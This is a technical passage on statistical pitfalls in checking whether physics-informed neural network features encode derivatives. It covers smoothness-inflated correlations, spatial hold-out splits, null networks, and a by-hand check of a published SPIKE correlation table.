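Shuffling the target's values among the grid points destroys the smoothness that causes the problem, so it is a poor way to find out what chance can produce. Patil and colleagues found that every concept they tested scored more than five standard deviations above its shuffled versions. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, slide one series along the other instead. They trim s points from each end of the first series, compute the correlation at every shift of the second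 from −s to s, and count the number B of shifts, including zero, at which the correlation is at least as strong as at zero. They prove that treating B/(s + 1) as a p-value keeps false positives at or below the stated rate, provided that the statistical behaviour of the shifted series does not change over time, a condition that a cooling bar does not meet. A researcher with a surrogate and many simulations can instead test whether feature and derivative maps from the same run correlate more strongly than maps from different runs.

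### Splitting the points

Smoothness also undermines held-out scores. Patil and colleagues randomly assign 80% of the grid points to fitting and 20% to evaluation. With this split, more than 99% of the interior test points have at least one immediate neighbour in the fitting set, with almost the same feature values and derivative. The score therefore measures how well the probe interpolates between known points, which is easy on a smooth field.

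Suppose a unit equals the position x and the target is sin x. A linear probe trained and tested on a random split of points between 0 and π/2 has a held-out R² of about 0.96. Between π/2 and π, the same fitted line has an R² of about −14, because the sine falls while the line keeps rising.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on real data by predicting forest biomass in central Africa from satellite and environmental variables. R² was 0.53 with a random split and 0.14 when they held out whole regions. A model that received only the map coordinates did about as well as the full model. This is worrying for PINNs because their hidden features are all functions of the coordinates. The drop may be smaller for a linear probe, which can't fit local detail nearly as closely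 as the random forest they used. But a probe with 128 weights is still flexible compared with a field that has only 36 effective samples.

It is safer to hold out a connected block of space or time and leave a gap between it and the fitting points. *LAWFUL* (2026) scores its velocity probes on five contiguous blocks of time with a gap of eight windows. *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026), which probes an atmospheric model, reserves whole years for testing. Tuning needs the same care. Patil and colleagues choose λ by generalised cross-validation, which approximates leaving out one point at a time and tends to make the penalty too small on a smooth field.

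For surrogates, the natural unit to hold out for testing is a whole simulation, but different simulations can still be very similar. In *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026), a randomly chosen test case of flow past an obstacle has the same schedule of inflow changes as training cases that differ only in speed. The study therefore adds a second split that holds out the 200 fastest flows.

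A block split can also make the test too hard. If the only shock is in the test block, the probe is trained without any steep slopes and may fail even if the units encode the slope well. For a Burgers PINN, splitting the data by time, with part of the shock's history in each block, would be a fairer test than splitting it by space.

### Removing a shared influence

A correlation can be far above chance and hold up in new regions, yet arise because the feature and the derivative both follow a third quantity, such as time. Partial correlation removes that quantity. The researcher regresses the feature h on the control c, regresses the derivative y on c, and correlates what is left over. With one control, this equals

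(r_hy − r_hc r_yc) / √[(1 − r_hc²)(1 − r_yc²)]

If the feature and the derivative each have a correlation of 0.9 with time and a correlation of 0.81 with each other, then time accounts for all of the correlation between them, and their partial correlation controlling for time is zero.

Patil and colleagues studied a PINN that had failed to learn a wave moving at speed 30. Its best atom had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t, the coordinate that moves with the wave. On their domain this coordinate depends almost entirely on t, and the partial correlation controlling for t was −0.04, so the original correlation came from t.

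Partial correlation removes only linear dependence on the control. On the S-shaped front described earlier, where u_x = u − u², a unit that computes u² depends only on u, yet its partial correlation with the slope, controlling for u, is exactly −1. Controlling for u² as well would leave no variation in either the unit or the slope. The method also fails when the derivative is a linear function of the control. On the cooling bar, u_xx is a multiple of u, so controlling for u removes all variation in u_xx, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

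A correlation that remains after controlling for obvious influences may not come from training. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) controls for time and the type of initial condition before scoring its probes of fluid models. An untrained network still reaches an R² of 0.73 for the logarithm of enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling.

### Why a low score does not show absence

Boundary conditions or symmetry can force a correlation to zero. Even without them, a low correlation between the derivative and the best-matching feature is weak evidence that the layer does not encode the derivative.

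One reason is that the derivative may be spread over several units, as with the earlier pair that held neighbouring values of a wave. For a larger case, suppose the field is the sum of sin(kx)/k for k from 1 to 25, so that its slope is the sum of cos(kx), and each of 25 units holds one of these cosines. Over a full period, every unit has a correlation of exactly 0.2 with the slope, well below what the best of 64 unrelated features would reach by chance on the smooth square above. Yet the units add up to exactly the slope, so a linear probe has an R² of 1. Such gaps also occur in real networks. For the steepness of the Burgers shock, Patil and colleagues report a probe R² of 0.85 and a best atom with |r| of only 0.41.

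Two units may also split the derivative by sign, since sparse autoencoder atoms and the units in many networks cannot go below zero. One unit might equal u_x where the field rises and zero elsewhere, while a second equals −u_x where the field falls and zero elsewhere. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the slope exactly. For a sine wave, each unit alone has an absolute correlation of 0.92 with the slope. The correlation is lower for a field that is flat except for two narrow flanks. If the slope is 1 on 5% of the points, −1 on another 5% and zero elsewhere, each unit has an absolute correlation of 0.73 and accounts for only 53% of the variance. When positive and negative slopes are equally common and equally steep, each unit in a perfect sign split has an absolute correlation of at least 0.71, which is half the variance, so a much lower score needs another explanation. In a PINN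 for the Schrödinger equation, Patil and colleagues found that one atom accounted for 35% of the variance of the solution's real part and that adding its opposite-signed partner raised this to 79%. Because 35% is well below half, splitting by sign was probably not the only reason the first atom scored low.

Finally, the encoding may be nonlinear. For a sine wave, a unit equal to u_x² gives the size of the slope at every point but not its sign. Its correlation with u_x over a full period is zero, and a linear probe on that unit also fails. Some nonlinear encodings still correlate strongly with the derivative. For the same wave, a unit equal to u_x³ has a correlation of 0.95 with u_x, because the cube rises whenever the slope does.

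In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark found quadratic encodings in practice. They trained 25 small transformers to infer a coefficient w from examples of y = wx and apply it to a new x. Depending on the model, the hidden layers encoded w linearly, quadratically or not at all. To find the nonlinear cases, they used a "Taylor probe", which searches for a combination a₁w + a₂w² + … that is a linear function of the hidden units. Applied to derivatives, it would find the unit that encodes u_x².

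A more general option is to replace the linear probe with a small neural network. But this network may compute the derivative itself, particularly if the layer still contains the field's values at neighbouring points, so its success shows less about how the layer stores the derivative. The network is most informative when it does no better than the linear probe. *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* tuned such a network over 24 configurations for five weather variables and found no significant improvement over the linear probe on any of them, which suggests that the model stores those variables in a linear form.

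## A published correlation table checked by hand

Miñoza published a table of correlations between SPIKE's hidden features and derivatives for eight equations. The table is unusually easy to check because the features depend on u alone and the paper gives every equation's starting profile as a formula. For many entries, a page of calculus is enough to find the correlation between u itself and the derivative, without running the network. Many of these values agree with the table, but others are incompatible with it.

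### The side branch

SPIKE stands for Sparse Physics-Informed Koopman-Enhanced. Its main part is an ordinary PINN with four hidden layers of 128 units. A side branch computes 64 features from the PINN's output u. Some of these features are learned mixtures of the library terms 1, u and u², and the rest come from a small neural network whose only input is the value of u. Miñoza calls the second group latent features.

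During training, the features, written together as a vector z, have to follow a linear rule:

dz/dt = A z

Here A is a single matrix for the whole field. The rule comes from Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system through functions of its state that evolve linearly. In one version of SPIKE, the software advances z by a time step of 0.01, using the matrix exponential of 0.01 A. It then penalises any difference between the result and the z that the branch computes from the PINN's output at the later time. Another penalty pushes the entries of A toward zero. The aim was to keep the PINN accurate beyond its training period, so the branch mainly serves to constrain the PINN.

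Miñoza left u_x, u_xx and u u_x out of the library to find out whether the latent features would come to follow derivatives anyway.

### The published correlations

For each target, Miñoza reports the largest correlation that any latent feature reached, using finite differences to estimate the derivatives:

| Equation | u | u_x | u_xx | u_t | u u_x | u³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat: u_t = a u_xx | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
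| Advection: u_t + c u_x = 0 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Burgers: u_t + u u_x = v u_xx | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Allen–Cahn: u_t = a u_xx + u − u³ | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Korteweg–de Vries (KdV): u_t + u u_x + u_xxx = 0 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Reaction–diffusion: u_t = a u_xx + R(u) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
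| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky: u_t + u u_x + u_xx + u_xxxx = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Schrödinger: i u_t + u_xx + \|u\|² u = 0 | 0.55 | – | 0.09 | – | – | – |

Miñoza takes the high values for u_xx, 0.99 for heat and 0.94 for KdV, as evidence that the branch learned representations correlated with diffusion without derivatives as inputs. Miñoza writes that the features encode "derivative-related information" but cautions that this is not symbolic extraction. Miñoza also writes that the branch learns these correlations "through solution structure", which is a fair description of the cause.

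Miñoza interprets the low values for u u_x differently, concluding that products of the field and its slope are harder to capture implicitly, so the library should include them explicitly. The paper interprets the high values for u³ as successful learning of polynomial features.

On SPIKE's project page, the Center for AI Research PH says the latent features correlate with "hidden structure", up to 0.99 with u_xx, but omits the caveat that such correlations fall short of symbolic extraction.

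### The heat row without a network

The remaining calculations are not Miñoza's. They use the initial and boundary conditions stated in the paper and assume that the test points cover the interval evenly.

For the heat equation, the stated interval runs from x = 0 to x = 1, the temperature is zero at both ends, and the initial profile is sin(πx). With the diffusion constant of 0.01 that the paper lists, the exact solution is

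u(x, t) = exp(−0.01 π² t) sin(πx)

Differentiating twice with respect to x gives

u_xx = −π² u

This is the heated bar from the start of the report in different coordinates, so u again has a correlation of exactly −1 with u_xx. In the table, one latent feature has a correlation of 1.00 with u, to two decimals. That feature must have nearly the same absolute correlation with u_xx, and the reported value is 0.99. Small errors in the PINN or in the finite differences could explain the 0.01 difference.

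The correlation with u³ is almost as easy to calculate. Over the interval, the averages of the first, second, third, fourth and sixth powers of sin(πx) are 2/π, 1/2, 4/(3π), 3/8 and 5/16. The covariance of u with u³ at time zero is therefore

3/8 − (2/π) × 4/(3π) ≈ 0.105

The variances of u and u³ are 0.095 and 0.132, and their covariance is 0.105, so the correlation is 0.105/√(0.095 × 0.132), or about 0.94. Cooling lowers it only to 0.93 over the whole time span. A slightly curved function of u could easily reach the reported value of 0.95.

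So a feature that only copies u would produce two of the row's highest numbers. No correlation on this field could distinguish a feature that follows curvature from one that follows temperature. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about equations. If a field satisfies a linear equation in a given set of candidate terms, it is the only such equation exactly when the terms are linearly independent on the field. Here u and u_xx are multiples of each other, so the field satisfies both u_t = 0.01 u_xx and u_t = −0.099 u. The second equation has no diffusion term, so under it each point cools independently of its neighbours.

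SPIKE's library contains u, so it could have expressed the second equation exactly. But the polynomial part of the rule the branch learned for u was +0.07 u², in the project page's notation, and Miñoza lists this form as incorrect. The latent features may have supplied the rest of the rule, but the 0.99 clearly did not show whether the branch had found a correct formula.

### Why the convection columns are near zero

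The columns for u_x and u u_x look like failures to learn. For most of the rows, however, calculus forces these correlations to be zero. Let f(u) be any feature computed from u, and let F be a function whose derivative is f. By the chain rule, f(u) u_x is the derivative of F(u) with respect to x. At any fixed time,

∫ f(u) u_x dx = F(u at the right end) − F(u at the left end)

If u has the same value at both ends, the right-hand side is zero. The same argument works with u f(u) in place of f(u), so

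∫ f(u) u u_x dx = 0

Choosing f = 1 shows that u_x and u u_x also average to zero. The covariance of a feature with either one is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and both terms are zero. This holds at every moment, so combining different times doesn't change the result.

This boundary identity holds for every feature that depends on u alone, even in an untrained network. The field doesn't have to solve the equation, as long as its end values match. This is because a curve that returns to its starting value crosses each level as often going up as going down. Steep stretches have larger slopes but take up less of the interval, and these two effects cancel exactly. *Characterization of stationary processes differentiable in mean square* cites a proof by Mazo and Salz of the equivalent result for random signals, that the expected derivative of a stationary, differentiable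 signal is zero given its current value.

Six rows of the table meet this condition under the boundary conditions that the paper states. Advection and KdV have periodic boundaries, yet their entries for u_x and u u_x are far from zero, which needs a separate explanation. In the other four rows, the entries are near zero, as the identity requires:

- **Heat and Burgers:** the boundary conditions hold u at zero at both ends.
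- **Reaction–diffusion:** the ends are insulated, meaning that the slope there is zero. The initial profile is a symmetric hump in the middle of the interval, so the solution stays symmetric and its two end values stay equal.
- **Kuramoto–Sivashinsky:** the boundary condition makes the field periodic over a length of 2π. The paper also gives the interval from 0 to 1 for every one-dimensional equation, which conflicts with this. But the starting profile, cos(x)(1 + sin(x)), happens to be 1 at x = 0 and 0.995 at x = 1, so u's initial correlation with u_x would be only about 0.02 on the shorter interval.

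The eight entries for u_x and u u_x in these four rows lie between 0.00 and 0.02. They would be just as small even if convection terms were very easy to learn, so they aren't evidence that these terms are hard to learn. Miñoza's advice to put u u_x in the library is still sound, because no function of u alone can represent it. These near-zero entries also aren't evidence about the PINN's own hidden layers, which take x and t as inputs.

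Calculus affects the u_xx column in the opposite way. If both the value and the slope of the field match at the two ends, integration by parts gives

∫ f(u) u_xx dx = −∫ f′(u) u_x² dx

where f′ is the derivative of f. The right-hand side is negative for any steadily increasing f, provided that the field is not constant. Every such feature therefore has a negative correlation with curvature. This makes sense on a graph, since a curve bends downward at its peaks and upward in its troughs. A copy of u will correlate with u_xx on any periodic field, and the only question is how strongly. If the field is a sum of waves sin(kx) with amplitudes a_k, the absolute correlation is

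Σ k² a_k² / √(Σ a_k² × Σ k⁴ a_k²)

The correlation between u and u_xx has magnitude 1 when u has a single wavelength, and the magnitude falls as the wavelengths become more varied. For u = sin x + 0.2 sin 10x, it is only 0.24. A sharp front contains many wavelengths, which may be why the Burgers value for u_xx is as low as 0.27. If so, the u_xx column mostly measures how close each field is to a single wave.

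### The correlations of u itself

The same kind of calculation is possible for every real-valued equation in the table. Each cell below gives the absolute correlation of u itself with the target at time zero, followed by the value Miñoza reports for the best latent feature. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky row uses the 2π interval.

| Equation | u_x | u_xx | u u_x | u³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
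| Advection | 0.00 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| Burgers | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.76 |
| KdV | 0.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

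In 19 of the 28 cells, the two numbers differ by less than 0.1. In the reaction–diffusion row, for example, the initial profile is exp(−50(x − 0.5)²), and the raw value of u on that profile already has a correlation of 0.72 with the curvature. The best latent feature reached 0.76.

The correlation of 1.00 in the KdV row means very little. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the stated profile, u = 2 sech²(x − 0.5), varies only from 1.57 to 2. Over that range u³ is almost a linear function of u, so a near-perfect correlation is easy to get. The profile's second derivative is exactly 4u − 3u², which is also nearly linear in u over that range.

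Some differences probably arise because the field changes after time zero. The Burgers profile starts as half a sine wave, with a correlation of 1.00 between u and u_xx, but then forms a steep front. Later changes can't account for all of the differences, though.

### Entries that do not fit

The heat equation makes u_t a constant multiple of u_xx, so a feature has the same absolute correlation with both. Patil and colleagues merged the two into a single target in their own heat experiment for this reason. The table, however, lists 0.99 for u_xx and 0.37 for u_t.

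The PINN's error in satisfying the heat equation is too small to explain the gap. The mean squared residual was at most 0.000012 for every version of SPIKE, while the variance of 0.01 u_xx in the exact solution is 0.00084, about 70 times as large. If the PINN's solution was close to the exact one, its u_t and u_xx must have correlated above 0.99. The feature that correlated at 0.99 with u_xx should then have correlated at 0.95 or higher with u_t.

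Random noise in the field is also an unlikely explanation. On a 100 × 100 grid, independent noise strong enough to reduce the score for u_t to 0.37 would reduce the score for u_xx to about 0.11.

For the advection equation, the stated initial profile is sin(2πx) with periodic ends, and the exact solution carries this wave along unchanged. The boundary identity then requires zero correlation for u_x, u u_x and u_t (u_t is a multiple of u_x), but the reported values are 0.96, 0.91 and 0.96. All six entries in the row lie between 0.91 and 0.98, which is more typical of a field that rises steadily across the interval. For example, u = exp(x − t) also satisfies the advection equation when c = 1, and its slope equals its value everywhere, but it breaks the periodic boundary condition.

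For KdV, the stated boundary condition is again periodic and the initial hump is symmetric, so the correlations for u_x and u u_x should be zero. The table lists 0.60 and 0.54.

**Allen–Cahn.** This row has the opposite problem. The stated profile, x² cos(πx), is 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. When the ends differ, the covariance of u with u_x at a given time is

(u_right − u_left) × [(u_right + u_left)/2 − ū]

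where ū is the average of u over the interval. For this profile ū is −2/π², or about −0.20, so the covariance is (−1) × (−0.50 + 0.20), which is about 0.30. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.32 and 1.09, gives a correlation of 0.86. A longer calculation of the same kind gives −0.99 for u u_x. Both entries in the table are 0.00.

The stated conditions also conflict with each other. They require the slope to be zero at x = 1, but the initial profile has a slope of −2 there.

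**Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.** The values for u_x and u u_x are as expected, but the 0.38 for u_xx is not. If the nonlinear term is small, a wave with k periods in a length of 2π grows at the rate k² − k⁴, which is 0 for k = 1 and −12 for k = 2. The shorter of the two waves in the initial profile should therefore die out quickly and leave a nearly pure sine wave. When the main effect of the nonlinear term is included, the correlation of u with u_xx over the whole time span should be about 0.95.

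An obvious possible explanation here is that the PINN did not solve the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The mean squared residual was at least 19 for every version with a side branch, while the largest term in the equation, u_xxxx, has a mean square of only about 33 at the start. The correlations in this row therefore describe a field that was not a solution. The Schrödinger residuals were similarly large, between 12 and 25.

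Miñoza describes the correlations for convection terms as "uniformly low" across all systems, but the column for u u_x contains 0.91 for advection and 0.54 for KdV.

### Possible causes

For a field whose derivatives are well resolved, the boundary identity can fail in only four ways. The end values may differ, the test points may cover the interval unevenly, the features may depend on something besides u, or the estimated slope may belong to a different field. Each of these could have happened here:

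- The PINN's training only penalises violations of the boundary conditions, so the end values of its output can differ.
- The appendix does not state which points or times went into the correlations. The paper uses scattered points for training and a regular grid for measuring residuals. If the correlations used only part of a wave, u and u_x could correlate strongly, as a sine and a cosine do over a quarter of a period.
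- The code may give the branch more inputs than the paper's definition does.
- The derivatives may come from a reference solution. If the PINN's wave lagged a quarter of a period behind the reference, its u would match the reference slope perfectly, up to sign and scale.

The runs may also have used different intervals from the stated ones, which would explain the zeros for Allen–Cahn. *Coordinate Encoding on Linear Grids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common benchmark with the same initial profile, but on the interval from x = −1 to x = 1 with periodic boundary conditions. The profile is −1 at both ends of that interval, so the boundary identity holds.

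The usual Burgers benchmark, as in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017), also uses the interval from −1 to 1. The field is zero at both ends of either interval, so the near-zero entries for Burgers can't be used to tell which interval Miñoza used.

For KdV, the field may have been a solitary wave that left the interval, although the stated boundary condition rules this out. A speed of 4 in Scholl and colleagues' formula for such a wave gives exactly the stated initial hump. That wave belongs to a version of the equation with 6 u u_x in place of u u_x, which is the version Patil and colleagues use. If the wave moved freely to the right, it would soon pass x = 1, leaving only its rising tail in the interval. Over the whole time span, the correlation of u would then be about 0.54 with u_x and about 0.62 with u u_x. These are close to the reported 0.60 and 0.54, but two similar numbers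 are weak evidence.

None of these explanations accounts for the 0.37 in the heat row unless u_t was estimated differently from the other derivatives. A copying or labelling mistake could explain any single entry. The published description does not show which causes were at work.

### Correlating u with every target first

In the table, the latent features include a close copy of u for most equations. In the rows that agree with the stated set-up, the features correlate with u_xx about as strongly as u itself does. This meets the weakest sense of "encodes", in which a feature correlates with a derivative over the points tested, but it isn't evidence that the branch learned anything specifically about derivatives.

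A high score also does not show that a term belongs to the equation. The best feature has a correlation of at least 0.88 with u³ in the heat, Burgers, KdV and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky rows, although none of these equations contains u³. In a separate list, Miñoza reports a correlation with u − u³ of 0.97 for Burgers, which lacks that term, and 0.85 for Allen–Cahn, which contains it.

A researcher could have seen most of this before training by correlating u itself with every target on the same points the features will use. If u already has a correlation of 1.00 with u_xx, a feature that scores 0.99 is no improvement on u. A score of zero doesn't mean a feature has failed if the symmetry of the problem forces the correlation to be zero.

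For features that depend only on u, the researcher can also compute a ceiling, the highest correlation with the target that any function of u could reach. The researcher sorts the points into narrow bins by u and replaces each point's target with the average target in its bin. The ceiling is the standard deviation of the replaced values divided by that of the original targets. Each bin needs enough points, because averages over a few points would make the ceiling too high.

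On a full sine wave, the ceiling is 0 for u_x and 1 for u_xx. If a feature depends only on u, a score well above its ceiling is a sign of an error in the data or the code. The 0.96 for advection probably comes from such an error. If a feature has other inputs, a score above the ceiling shows that it carries information about the derivative that the local value of u does not.

PINN layers need a stronger baseline, because their features also depend on x and t. Patil and colleagues tried to predict each term of three equations from a cubic polynomial in x, t and the network's output. For the advection terms, the polynomial reached an R² of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.96, so it accounted for much of what a probe on the last hidden layer could recover. For the diffusion terms, it reached only 0.36, 0.58 and 0.70, compared with about 0.99 for the probe. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since the polynomial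 has 20 terms and the probe uses 128 units. But it suggests that the hidden layer holds the second derivatives in a form not readily available from the output and the coordinates.

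## Controls that show what training contributed

A linear probe can recover a derivative from a network even when training contributed nothing to the result. The derivative may be easy to compute from the coordinates or from u, or the probe may be flexible enough to fit almost any smooth map. A control measures how high the score would be for these reasons alone. The researcher repeats the analysis with one change, such as replacing the trained network with an untrained one or the derivative with a meaningless target.

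### Control tasks for language probes

Researchers who study language models met this problem first. Their probes could predict grammatical properties of words, such as part of speech, very accurately from a model's hidden features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the features encoded these properties or the probe had learned them during fitting. They gave every word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. No language model could have encoded these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

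A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe did about as well on the real task but could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising, so its success was much weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity.

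Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but objected that random labels make a task unlike real language. With such labels, the word "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, so the best possible model would only memorise. The same objection applies to physical fields. A target with an unrelated random value at every grid point does not resemble a derivative, and a probe that fails on it may still be able to fit any smooth map.

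### Why shuffling the grid points is a useless control

Shuffling the derivative's values among the grid points creates that kind of target. With the 4,000 held-out points that Patil and colleagues use, the correlation between a feature and a shuffled target has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The correlation between the two unrelated smooth maps in the earlier example would have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so it would typically be ten of the shuffled test's standard deviations from zero.

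A better random target keeps the smoothness of the original. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to make such targets for maps of brain activity. The method splits a map into patterns of different wavelengths, randomly mixes patterns of similar wavelength, and adds the results together. The new map is as smooth as the old one, but its peaks are in different places. On a regular grid, a researcher can get a similar result by taking the Fourier transform, randomising the phase of each wave and transforming back.

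Randomizing the phases works poorly for a shock, because a shock is steep only where many waves line up, and random phases spread that steepness over the whole domain. Even with a good surrogate map, the comparison can't show whether training mattered. It can show that a feature matches the derivative better than unrelated smooth maps do, but a feature of an untrained network may do that too.

### Null networks

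The more direct control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had another language model describe each learned feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. When each word was given a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks had probably passed on structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues recommend that such studies routinely include randomised baselines.

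Patil and colleagues compare each PINN with 20 to 23 null networks. Five are untrained networks of the same shape, and the rest are PINNs they trained on other problems. They evaluate every null network on the same grid, stretching or shifting x to fit that network's training domain. Then they standardise its units, fit a new probe and train a new sparse autoencoder. They need a new probe each time because a probe fitted to one network's units would be meaningless on another's. A trained PINN "beats the null" if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the null scores.

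Counting gives a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning experiment that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, uses the formula

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null networks. With 20 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The 95th percentile of 20 scores lies very close to the second highest, so a PINN could beat it and still have a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095. The formula also treats the null networks as independent, although most of Patil and colleagues' null networks come in groups of three trained on the same problem. A narrow win over their threshold is therefore weak evidence, and a wide one needs no p-value.

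The same paper applies the test to BERT, a language model, with 100 randomly reinitialised copies as null networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer.

How the researcher randomises a network also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than its initial weights did. In a PINN, larger weights let a unit's output change more steeply, so an untrained network might fail at a shock just because its weights are small. Comparing with PINNs trained on other problems partly guards against this, but replacing the trained PINN's weights with random ones of the same scale would be a more direct check.

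For SPIKE, the natural null network would be an untrained side branch that receives the trained PINN's output. On the heat equation, any unit in that branch that was roughly linear in u would correlate almost perfectly with u_xx.

### Smooth solutions give every network a high score

Patil and colleagues' probes scored almost perfectly on every network for the heat equation. The heat PINN's atoms also did no better than the null networks' atoms on any of the three quantities tested. The PINN had learned its solution to within 0.1%, so the test was at fault.

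This result is to be expected, because an untrained network with a fitted linear output is itself a method for solving differential equations. The method fixes the hidden layer at random and finds the output weights by least squares, which is almost what a linear probe does. *An Extreme Learning Machine-Based Method for Computational PDEs in Higher Dimensions* (2023) reports that on smooth solutions the method's errors fall exponentially as the number of random units or training points grows, and can reach machine precision. Deng, He and Wang (2025) explain in *Adaptive feature capture method for solving partial differential equations* that accuracy drops sharply near steep gradients, because random units spread their transitions evenly over the domain and too few of them change there.

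The derivative of a smooth field is usually smooth too, so 128 random units can reproduce it. Researchers need solutions with fronts or shocks to find out what training contributed.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Patil and colleagues trained 36 PINNs, three for each of twelve problems. They developed their analysis on six of these problems: the heat equation, Burgers' equation, the Allen–Cahn equation, the Schrödinger equation, and advection at speeds of 1 and 30. They tested 25 quantities, such as the absolute slope of each solution. The linear probe beat the null on 16 of them and the best atom on 13. The clearest cases came from the Burgers shock. For the absolute slope, the probe's R² was 0.85, compared with 0.43 for the null. For the diffusion term, it was 0.66, compared with 0.07.

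A researcher who has already seen such results can unintentionally choose the layer, quantities and threshold that make them look best. To prevent this, Patil and colleagues wrote five predictions and their scoring rules into the analysis code before training PINNs on the test equations. They also stored a timestamped record beforehand with a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change. A probe's R² had to exceed the null's by at least 0.05, and a prediction held if at least two thirds of its items passed.

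The test used three equations in which sharp features form or spread: Burgers' equation starting from a Gaussian hump, a modified Burgers' equation with u² u_x in place of u u_x, and an advection–diffusion equation in which a front moves and gradually widens. The table gives the probe's R² for each derivative term, averaged over three PINNs. The null column is the 95th percentile at layer 5, the last hidden layer. The final column shows how well a cubic polynomial in x, t and the PINN's output predicts the same term.

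| Equation | Term | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Null | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, Gaussian start | u u_x | 0.387 | 0.792 | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.836 |
| Burgers, Gaussian start | v u_xx | 0.077 | 0.747 | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.361 |
| Modified Burgers | u² u_x | 0.414 | 0.855 | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Modified Burgers | v u_xx | 0.194 | 0.711 | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| Advection–diffusion | a u_x | 0.772 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.963 |
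| Advection–diffusion | D u_xx | 0.282 | 0.801 | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.703 |

All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 items passed. The probe and the best atom both beat the null on all six terms. The absolute slope and absolute curvature beat the null on all three equations, but the absolute value of u did not, as predicted.

The remaining prediction was that the probe's score would grow more from layer 3 to layer 5 than it does in null networks. This held for five terms. For the diffusion term in the Gaussian Burgers problem, for example, the score grew by 0.91, compared with 0.09 in the null networks. The exception was the advection term in the advection–diffusion equation, which a probe could already recover fairly well at layer 3. Its score grew by 0.23, less than the 0.30 in the null networks.

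The growth comes from training, which has arranged the later layers so that a linear probe can read the derivatives from them. These layers contain no new information, because they are computed from the coordinates alone, and the coordinates determine every derivative. This arrangement can arise without any unit that represents curvature. To produce a steep front, a network needs units that switch from low to high at the front. If several units switch at slightly different positions, the difference between two of their outputs approximates the slope of the step, and a combination of three approximates its curvature.

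A network fitted directly to the solution's values, with no equation in its training, would need such units too, but the null set contains none of these networks. Patil and colleagues conclude that trained PINNs encode the terms of their own equation. Their results show that training on a problem makes its terms much easier to decode, but not whether training on the equation was necessary or learning the shape of the solution would have been enough. A researcher could find out by adding networks trained only on solution values to the comparison.

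Individual atoms show the effect of training much less clearly than probes do. For the diffusion term in the Gaussian Burgers problem, the best atom had an average correlation of 0.68 with the term's absolute value, and the 95th percentile for the null networks was 0.52. A researcher without null networks might well publish a correlation of 0.52 as a finding. The slope of the Burgers shock, discussed earlier, is another example. The probe had an R² of 0.85, and the best single atom had only 0.17. Patil and colleagues predicted a similar gap between probe and atom for the slope of a KdV pulse and found a gap of 0.52.

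### What the input and output already explain

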